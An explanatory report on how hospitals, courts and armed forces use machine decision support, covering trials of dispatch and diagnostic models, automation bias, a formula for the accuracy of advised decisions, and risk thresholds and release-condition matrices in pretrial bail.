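# Fitting machine decision support to the rules and norms of hospitals, courts and armed forces

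## Decision support and the institutions that use it

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction, alert, ranking, recommendation or draft to use in a decision that the person still makes. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be deteriorating, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing if released, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and propose targets. Developers usually justify these systems by arguing that the software predicts something better than the person would alone. Yet better prediction does not reliably produce better decisions, as a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre clearly showed.

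*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a model that analyses the audio of emergency calls and updates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a preset level, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. In the 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. But dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1% of the arrests in the trial, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain. They were also no faster, although the alert typically appeared about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

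The dispatchers had some reason to hesitate, because the model, though more sensitive than they were, raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest, compared with 55.8% of the arrests that dispatchers suspected. Obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but required 1,519 more emergency ambulance runs, a rise of 2.7%. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a modest benefit. It enrolled only calls that the model had already flagged, and unaided dispatchers missed fewer than one in ten arrests on those calls, but the investigators had planned for a difference of ten percentage points.

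Later evidence has not overturned this result. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials. Both had weaknesses in design or conduct, and neither showed consistent improvement. Elsewhere in medicine, a model's advice sometimes helps doctors, but they still do worse than the model alone. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which used written cases of kidney disease, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time without a language model and 57.5% with one. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, did so 77.1% of the time. People can also rely too much on a machine, accepting its output without enough checking or missing what it does not flag,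 which is known as automation bias.

### Support and automation

Decision support leaves a person to judge the case, whereas an automated decision takes effect without anyone doing so. A Copenhagen dispatcher could ignore an alert, but when a lender's computer declines an application overnight, nobody is in a position to ignore the output.

Calling software "decision support" does little to show that a person is making the decision, because someone can be present and contribute nothing. The provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the UK's Data Protection Act, which Parliament rewrote in 2025, classify a law-enforcement decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, noted evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply this idea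 inconsistently.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA supplied a score and lenders decided whether to lend, but the court held that producing the score was an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, explains that the judges relied on the German court's account that lenders refused almost everyone whose score was too low. On that reasoning, a decision support system can become an automated decision if its users come to rely on it heavily, even if the software doesn't change.

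In American health care the distinction also determines how much regulation a product faces. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinicians. Under the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and not to rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that fails the criteria is still regulated as a device, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). FDA now takes the position that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, according to another law firm, Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A dispatcher with seconds to act on a call faces this problem,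 though the Copenhagen centre is governed by Danish law.

### Who decides, and under what rules

Hospitals, courts and armed forces had established ways of making decisions long before they adopted decision-support software. Formal rules are binding written requirements, such as statutes, treatment protocols, sentencing guidelines and rules of engagement. Professional norms are unwritten expectations about conduct that members of a profession enforce on each other. Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves the decision-maker to judge the individual case. Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision and the duty to answer for it.

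On an English hospital ward, a consultant (a senior specialist) leads the team, and junior doctors write many of the prescriptions. They answer to the consultant, to the hospital and to the General Medical Council, which can end a doctor's right to practise. For a suspected infection, the hospital's guideline, a formal rule, names the antibiotic to start with, and the doctor has discretion to choose another if, say, the patient is allergic to it. Whether anyone stops the drug a few days later depends partly on a norm. *Mapping the decision pathways of acute infection management in secondary care*, a qualitative study of UK hospital physicians, describes "prescribing etiquette", an unwritten code that includes a reluctance to interfere with a colleague's antibiotic choices. Junior doctors interviewed for *ePrescribing-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship Practices in an English National Health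 Service Hospital* did not feel able to question a consultant's prescription, and *Understanding the complexities of antibiotic prescribing behaviour in acute hospitals*, a synthesis of earlier research, found the same deference more widely. A junior doctor who receives a correct alert to stop the drug may therefore continue it.

At a bail hearing, a judge or magistrate makes the decision. The main formal rule in US federal courts, the Bail Reform Act of 1984, requires the judge to choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure the defendant's return to court and the safety of others. The word "reasonably" leaves wide discretion. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and a higher judge can review the order. Norms matter too. Judges and lawyers who share a courthouse often agree on the usual bail for a common charge, and a judge who strays far from it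 will hear objections. Sentencing is similar, in that a federal judge must calculate a guideline range but may depart from it for stated reasons.

One tool used in this setting is the risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person or case. Researchers disagree about whether such scores predict better than judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, covers one study in which an algorithm improved on judges' release decisions in simulation, and another in which recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score used in the United States, produced more errors than judges made alone.

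In a military headquarters, the staff prepares decisions and the commander makes them. Intelligence officers assess the target, planners propose the weapon, and a legal adviser gives an opinion that the commander may reject but must answer for rejecting. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Higher command issues rules of engagement, which can be stricter. For example, they may let a commander approve a strike only up to a stated level of expected civilian harm and reserve anything above it for a more senior officer. Below that level, the commander has discretion to weigh advantage against harm. Staff officers are commonly expected to voice doubts before the commander decides and to carry out the decision afterwards, so they have only a short time to question a machine's output. The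 commander answers to superiors and, for unlawful attacks, to military or international courts.

Fit is how far a system's outputs, timing and users match the rules, norms and routines of the decision it serves. An antibiotic alert, for example, fits badly if it goes to someone whom etiquette discourages from acting on it. Reviews of clinical systems also suggest that fit matters. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that in studies with real clinical benefit, the system's output was linked to one specific action that the recipient could take at once, such as an anaesthetist's response to a warning of falling blood pressure. Sepsis warnings, which several people had to interpret and pass on, gave more variable results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* similarly distinguishes systems built into clinical workflows from those that deliver passive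 alerts. Both reviews compare different tools for different illnesses, so fit is one of several possible explanations for the results. Few of the underlying studies measured it; only 4.7% of the records in the first review reported any verified measure of workflow or process.

### From record to review

Machine advice passes through seven stages on its way to an outcome: record, prediction, recommendation, delivery, human decision, action and review. In Copenhagen, the record was the audio of the call, though the model processed only 74.7% of calls because of downtime. The prediction was a probability of cardiac arrest. A threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the system recommends or requires an action, turned that probability into a recommendation to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. The system delivered the recommendation as a conspicuous notice on the dispatcher's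 main screen. The dispatcher then decided whether to follow the notice or override it. An override is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The action was to send the vehicles and coach the caller through chest compressions. For the review, investigators matched the calls to Denmark's cardiac arrest registry and learned which alerts had been right.

The loss came after the prediction stage. The model's sensitivity in live use was 85.0%, almost the same as the 84.1% it had reached on past calls. The alert reached the screen, but the dispatchers' judgement barely changed. There was a further drop at the action stage, which the model did nothing to address. Dispatchers in the alert group recognised 93.1% of the arrests but began instructions for chest compressions in only 64.8% of the calls.

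The difficulty of each stage depends on the institution. Review is comparatively easy when a registry records every cardiac arrest. It is much harder in a bail court, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a hearing, so nobody finds out whether a high score was right.

### Eleven mismatches between tool and work

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, offer terms for what goes wrong along such a path. They define sociotechnical challenges as those that occur as care professionals adopt machine learning tools and use them repeatedly, and that arise from dissonance between the tool and the "norms, interpretive schemes, and facilities" that structure professional practice. Interpretive schemes are the mental models that people bring to their work, and facilities are the material properties of the technology.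 Their "norms" include written protocols as well as etiquette, so the term covers both formal rules and professional norms as defined above.

One older explanation is that designers have too simple a picture of the people they design for. Another is that technology is too rigid to follow human behaviour. Reinmund and colleagues object that each explanation leaves out the other's cause, and that both neglect what users do once they have the tool.

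The researchers began with fieldwork between December 2022 and May 2023 at a social welfare organisation in England that was introducing a machine learning tool into a falls prevention programme for older people. The lead researcher observed for more than 100 hours and held 53 interviews. The team then reviewed 22 longitudinal studies of tools in use and ran five workshops with 15 health and social care practitioners, who sorted the mismatches by the point at which each was most likely to arise.

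| Stage | Mismatch | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Data inconsistencies | Inputs depart from the expected format, type or unit | A hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test for heart damage while introducing a deterioration warning |
| | Poor environmental conditions | The workplace degrades the data | Staff took eye-screening photographs in rooms that were not dark enough |
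| | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or policy limits access to data | An Indian health programme sought people excluded by caste, but recording caste would expose them to misuse of the data |
| Interpret output | Hidden predictors | Practitioners use information the model lacks | Visual cues |
| | Mismatched objectives | The model predicts something other than what the user must decide | Child welfare workers attend to immediate risk; the tool predicts long-term re-referral |
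| | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the user at the moment of decision | Overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver computer-generated medical histories |
| Initiate action | Insufficient causal information | Users seek causes from a tool that only predicts | Staff tried to choose services from the model's most influential factors, which no service could change |
| | Value conflicts | Use exposes disagreement over the organisation's values | A tool for eye doctors raised a dispute over the right to dissent |
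| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool changes established lines of communication | A sepsis tool (Sepsis Watch) removed the need for face-to-face discussion |
| | Limited understanding | Users cannot tell how the tool works | Radiologists struggled with predictions that contradicted their own |
| | Additional labour | The tool creates new work | Care workers had to collect and enter data |

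Reinmund and colleagues trace the mismatches to three processes. Some begin in design, when managers far from the point of care decide what the model will predict. A target chosen to reduce long-term costs may be of little use to staff facing an urgent case. Others come from technical limits, such as using statistical associations to represent complex social circumstances. The rest appear as users adapt the tool or their own routines in ways the designers did not foresee.

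They call this account of the three processes provisional, and the whole framework comes from care settings. The workshops support assigning each mismatch to a stage, but they do not measure how often it occurs or how much harm it does. In *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka later turned the eleven categories into workshop cards and tried them with 26 practitioners at two UK organisations. Participants found that the cards helped them see how tool and organisation depended on each other, but thought the ready-made remedies too prescriptive. The trial assessed how valuable participants thought the method was, but did not test whether the tools later worked better.

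Some of the categories apply fairly easily to other institutions. A bail score that predicts any new arrest has mismatched objectives when the judge must ask which conditions would make release safe. An intelligence assessment that reaches the staff after the commander has approved the strike is a decision point disconnect. The framework is less useful for appeal courts and chains of command because its stages end when someone acts on the output, which is when much of the work of answering for a decision begins in courts and armed forces.

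## How much of a model's accuracy reaches the decision

A model's advice usually matters only when the model and the person would have given different answers. The Copenhagen model could help only in calls where the dispatcher had missed a cardiac arrest and then believed the alert. The gain in accuracy from the advice therefore depends on how people respond when the model disagrees with them, and can be calculated with a short formula.

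### A formula for advised decisions

Suppose a doctor judges whether a scan shows a blood clot, then sees the model's answer, and then makes a final decision. Every case falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the model is right, only the doctor is right, or both are wrong. If the doctor keeps any answer that the model shares, then

accuracy of the final decision = P(both right) + a × P(only model right) + b × P(only person right)

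where P is the share of all cases that fall into the group. The value a is how often the person accepts advice that corrects them, and b is how often they rightly hold to their own view when the advice is wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) the same quantities appear as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

In an invented example, a model is right in 85% of cases and a person in 75%, and both are right in 68%. Only the model is right in 17% of cases, only the person in 7%, and neither in 8%. If the person accepts the model's answer in 30% of the cases where only the model is right, and keeps their own answer in 90% of the cases where only they are right, their final accuracy is 68 + 0.3 × 17 + 0.9 × 7 = 79.4%.

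| How the person treats the advice | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Mostly keeps their own view | 0.3 | 0.9 | 79.4% |
| Always defers | 1 | 0 | 85.0% |
| Mostly follows the model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 85.4% |
| Always recognises which of them is right | 1 | 1 | 92.0% |

The pair beats the model alone when b × P(only person right) is greater than (1 − a) × P(only model right), meaning that overrides fix the model's mistakes more often than they spoil its right answers. In the example, a person with b = 0.9 must accept more than 63% of the model's corrections for the pair to beat the model. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition that makes no assumption about how the person reaches the final decision.

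When a person and a model disagree, nobody knows at the moment of decision which is right. A person who cannot tell and follows the model in 60% of disagreements accepts 60% of its correct advice (a = 0.6) and rejects 40% of its wrong advice (b = 0.4). Their accuracy is 81%, and they would do best to defer every time. When the model is more accurate than the person, the pair can beat it only if a and b add up to more than 1, meaning that the person accepts advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

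Both of the mixed cases in the table add up to 1.2. By this measure the two people are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and the six-point difference in their accuracy comes entirely from whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticizes on related grounds the usual definition of "appropriate reliance", which is following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. That definition mixes up what a person believes about the model's general accuracy with how well they judge the case at hand. Information about the model's past accuracy may correct the general belief, but it doesn't show which of today's outputs is wrong.

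### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias appears in the formula as a low b, whether the person gives up a right answer because of a wrong alert or takes the system's silence for an all-clear. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions drivers who followed navigation systems into rivers and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

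Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because an algorithm produced it, shows up as a low value of *a*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives other possible causes, including confidence in one's own ability and a belief that the system's advice is inferior.

Neither number is proof of bias. People also discount advice from other people, so a low a may have little to do with algorithms. A low b can be sensible, since a person who always defers to the invented model has a b of zero and still does ten points better than they would alone. Overall accuracy can't separate these explanations either, because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out, the same improvement can come from accepting correct advice more often or from distinguishing better between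 correct and incorrect advice.

To estimate a and b, researchers need to record the person's answer both before and after the advice. Campagner and colleagues collected seven clinical studies that did so. The table gives a and b calculated from their counts.

| Task | a | b | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.16 | 0.91 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
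| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.41 | 0.86 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.37 | 0.85 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 0.34 | 0.85 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 0.34 | 0.78 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.81 | 0.90 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.64 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the first four studies, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians who used it did worse than it would have done alone. Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest this happened because clinicians often did not accept the model's corrections. On the knee scans, radiologists changed their minds in only 46 of the 284 cases where the model alone was right. The paper instead describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong model makes people less ready to correct it. But clinicians in those four studies held to a right answer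 85% to 91% of the time, so they had kept most of their readiness to contradict the model.

These figures need some caution. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI system, and all seven asked clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. Clinicians also sometimes abandoned an answer that matched the model's, which the simple formula rules out. On the spinal X-rays they did this in 26 of 191 cases, and in 16 of those the abandoned answer was correct.

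Reliance can be much better than this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed only 3.9% of the chances to be corrected and were misled in 1.7% of the cases they had first answered correctly. Perhaps the right answer to a question is easier to recognise than the right reading of a scan. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

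### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

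People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, so the result is directly relevant to decision support.

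The average combines very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One study in the review used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

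Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation, consistent with the formula, is that people tend to favour their own answers. When they are more accurate than the model, this habit does little harm, and a few good corrections make the pair more accurate than either alone. When the model is more accurate, the same habit loses much of what it could add. The clinical studies fit this explanation. Clinicians separated right advice from wrong somewhat better when judging bleeding (a and b add up to 1.21) than when judging ulcerative colitis (1.11). Yet only the colitis group beat its model, because those clinicians were already more accurate than the model without its advice.

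Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so their results may not hold for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI only, drawing 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The gain over unassisted people was similar (g = 0.53). The shortfall against the better of the person or the AI working alone was, if anything, larger (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

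The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to performance, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over unassisted people. Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the task also showed better results, which the earlier review had too few studies to establish. The researchers treat both findings as exploratory, since studies that share one feature often share others. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Two largely separate bodies of research now support the direction of the main result, but its size is less certain.

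A person working with a model can still outperform it, even when the model is more accurate than the person alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked default judgments, which courts make against a party who fails to respond, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. Assisted reviewers generally did better than both, because they accepted many of the assistant's corrections and it misled them in only a few cases per requirement. The assistant's mistakes may be unusually easy to spot when people check a file against a list of requirements.

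### Radiologists and the same evidence counted twice

A radiology experiment helps to explain why people combine advice badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They read some images with no other information, some with an AI system's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

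The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though their own probability estimates moved towards the system's. The predictions helped when the system was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Clinical history did improve the radiologists' readings, so they had access to useful information that the system lacked, which makes a high b possible.

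Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best described the radiologists' behaviour. The radiologists gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. To see the effect of the second error, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a radiologist's reading raises it to 75%, or odds of three to one. If the system's output were independent evidence of the same strength, the combined odds would be nine to one, or 90%. But if the radiologist and the system are both responding to the same shadow, the output adds almost nothing and the probability should stay near 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too sure and may treat a healthy patient.

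The researchers show mathematically that if radiologists' only error were giving the AI's advice too little weight, they would still do better with it than without it. Counting shared evidence twice, however, can make the advice harmful. The researchers calculate that while radiologists make these errors, most cases are best handled by either a radiologist alone or the AI system alone. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with AI assistance.

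### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual reference sources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

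Later trials have weakened this apparent evidence that doctors gain almost nothing from such a model. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. In the nephrology trial with GPT-5, assistance closed about half of the gap between the doctors and the model. Assisted doctors did not clearly outperform the model in either trial.

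All three trials used written cases, which probably favours the model. Whoever wrote each case had already chosen which symptoms and test results to include, whereas a doctor on a ward has to find them. Written cases also leave out what a doctor learns from examining and talking to the patient. A model that outperforms doctors in such trials may therefore have a smaller lead in practice.

### When nobody consults the system

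The formula assumes the person always looks at the advice. If they consult it in only a share u of cases, and those cases resemble the rest, their accuracy is their unassisted accuracy plus u times the gain from advice. In the invented example, someone who would reach 85.4% with the model but opens it half the time reaches 80.2%. Improving the advice, or the person's judgement of it, cannot recover this loss.

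*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) studies adoption, a person's voluntary and consistent use of a tool, and distinguishes it from reliance, which a and b describe. Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024. Some were practitioners in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, and others were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Four things shaped adoption: the person's professional background, their view of the tool, the consequences they might face, and the effects they expected on others, such as clients or employers.

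In the study, use of the same kind of tool varied greatly with the setting. Tools that search and organise large collections of documents were popular with the journalists, and interviewees from law and the public sector also described their use. Doctors spend much of their time reading records too, yet the medical interviewees said that clinicians seldom used such tools. These interviewees doubted the added value and asked who would be liable for a mistake. One pointed out that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and algorithms do not. The researchers note that a journalist who makes a mistake during research may face only a mild reprimand.

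In law, one interviewee raised two concerns that have nothing to do with a tool's accuracy. When a risk score replaces a probation officer's assessment, defence lawyers cannot question the score the way they can cross-examine an expert witness. The interviewee also thought that judges might avoid AI tools because a bad outcome could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office.

Not using a tool is not always a mistake. The same interviewee observed that a junior lawyer who has read every document knows the case in a way that a search tool cannot replace. The study is small, with only two participants from law, and it may understate resistance because it recruited people who already had experience with AI. Several participants said that clinicians and others were warming to the tools as they used them, and the systems have improved greatly since the interviews, so the four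 factors will probably stay relevant longer than the particular attitudes the study recorded.

### What laboratory studies leave out

Most experiments measure a person over a short period, but reliance changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced an AI tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. Across 117,063 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in its first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or stopped checking. Only 3.8% of the patients whose scans the tool had read returned for another scan within 30 days, so in most disagreements nobody learned who had been right. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

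Workload also changed over the same period, with the number of these scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubling from 5.3 to 10.4. Reading times and patient death rates stayed roughly stable, but the study was descriptive, so it is not evidence of what the tool itself caused. Participants in an experiment only have to answer the cases, whereas clinicians on a busy ward have to check the advice while caring for other patients. Interviewees told Yu and colleagues that any extra effort can be enough to stop people using a tool.

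Experiments also tend to test people one at a time, whereas doctors discuss difficult cases with colleagues. An interviewee in the adoption study contrasted these discussions with tools that give a single recommendation and allow no questions. A colleague can persuade someone to keep a right answer that the model contradicts, or discourage them from acting on a correct alert, as with antibiotic prescribing in English hospitals.

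Participants in experiments rarely face blame for a wrong decision. A doctor who expects blame for departing from the system has a reason to follow it even when it seems wrong, which lowers b, while a doctor who expects blame for trusting it has a reason to ignore it, which lowers a. The adoption study found considerable uncertainty about which of these choices a court or an employer would punish. Judges who depart from risk scores may face similar pressures.

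Rules change which comparison is useful. In the invented example, always deferring to the model gives 85% accuracy, more than most ways of using its advice, but some laws, such as the UK's provisions on automated decisions, may prevent an institution from doing this. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is with people working alone, and on that comparison the average effect of AI help is clearly positive. Rules can also require more than a correct answer. A US federal judge must give written reasons for detention, for example, whereas participants in most of these experiments only had to choose a response.

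## Turning a prediction into an action the rules allow

Suppose a risk score is perfectly calibrated, so that of every 100 defendants it rates at 30%, police would arrest exactly 30 again if the court released them all. Detaining all 100 prevents 30 arrests but jails 70 people who would not have been arrested again. Releasing all 100 spares the 70 but allows the 30 arrests. Even a judge who trusts the score completely has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and a more accurate score would not settle that.

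### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability of the bad outcome if nobody acts. B is the harm averted by acting when action is needed, and C is the harm of acting needlessly. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the decision-maker should act when p is above

p* = C / (B + C)

The formula comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, as *The threshold model revisited* explains. It can also be used to work out a person's weights from their choices. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful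 as an unnecessary biopsy. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the weights are usually subjective, so another patient could reasonably choose differently.

Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk of a new arrest before trial, and the court counts needless detention as one unit of harm and the gain from a necessary detention as four (C = 1, B = 4). The threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%, so the court detains the defendant. If the court weighs the two equally (C = B), the threshold is 50% and the court releases the defendant. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases, but the decision changes with the weights, which come from the law and the institution.

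B is a net figure, because detention also harms people who would have committed a crime. If H is the harm of detention and V the harm of the crime it prevents, then C = H and B = V − H, and the threshold simplifies to H / V. The court with the 20% threshold assumes the crime is five times as harmful as the detention.

Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that courts may not discount the detainee's suffering, since the law forbids punishment before trial. They asked survey respondents to compare the harm of incarceration with the harm of being a crime victim. Respondents regarded even short periods in jail as so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime, far above 20%, would justify them. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

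The consequences also fall on other people. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) includes the jobs that defendants lose, the court resources spent when people abscond, and the fear of victims and neighbours. Hospitals face a similar problem with alerts, because a lower threshold finds more sick patients but gives staff more alerts to answer.

### From score to release conditions

Instead of detaining a defendant or releasing them unconditionally, a court can impose lesser restraints, such as GPS monitoring. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asks what level of risk would justify them. Many American courts answer this with a release-conditions matrix, a grid that matches risk scores to levels of supervision.

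The scores often come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates defendants from 1 to 6 on each of two risks, failure to appear in court (FTA) and new criminal arrest (NCA), and sometimes adds a flag for violence. Staff calculate the scores from points. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), gives one FTA point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and two for a single missed hearing in the past two years. A defendant with all three has four points, which converts to an FTA score of 4.

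New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out a twelve-step procedure built around a grid, and several of the steps depend on the charge. For a defendant who scores 4 on both scales, the grid gives monitoring level 2, but the recommendation changes with the charge.

| Charge | Effect of the charge | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| An indictable offence on none of the special lists | None | Level 2: one phone call and one meeting a month |
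| Possessing a handgun without a permit | Adds one level | Level 3: a phone call and a meeting every other week |
| First-degree robbery | Replaces the grid | No release |
| Possessing a machine gun | Replaces the grid, as statute requires | No release |

A final step checks whether the law allows detention. If the charge is too minor for detention, a recommendation against release based on high scores drops to level 3. Judges make the final decision in every case.

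Officials chose every part of this procedure, including the contents of the grid. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, assigns scores of 4 and 4 to the lowest level, which consists of the conditions required by statute and reminders of court dates. A 6 on either scale leads New Jersey to recommend against release, unless the charge is too minor, whereas in Calaveras it leads to phone check-ins, a monthly office visit and any conditions that suit the case.

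Part of that difference comes from a second choice, whether to include detention in the grid. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves it out because detention is a legal question that requires a hearing, so judges should use the grid only after deciding to release someone. California Courts (2024) give the same advice for a different risk tool.

Jurisdictions also treat the violence flag differently. New Jersey recommends against release when a defendant has both the flag and a violent charge. The *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* raises a flagged defendant by one level, and Arizona Courts recommend maximum conditions if the judge releases the person.

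In New Jersey the lists of charges came partly from political pressure. In April 2017 the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) passed on the views of police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify the PSA and the framework. That year New Jersey Courts announced that defendants facing any of 13 weapons charges would receive a "no release" recommendation regardless of their scores. A 2022 statute then required the same for certain gun offences, as New Jersey Courts (2022) explained when they revised the framework.

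APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, written in 2021 with Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, urges courts to drop automatic increases for serious charges, recommendations to detain, and money bail. It also advises against colouring grid cells red or orange, as New Jersey does, because the colours can alarm judges about people who will probably succeed on release. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, still offers a sample grid from Mesa County, Colorado, that plots risk against the seriousness of the charge.

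APPR points out that no reliable research supports the idea that people with more serious charges are more likely to miss court or be arrested again, which is a claim about p in the formula. Supporters of automatic increases could reply that a person on a serious charge might do something worse next time, which would raise B and lower the threshold. That is also a factual claim, and a legislature that relies on it should have evidence for it. APPR accepts the underlying worry, since someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and it leaves such cases to the judge.

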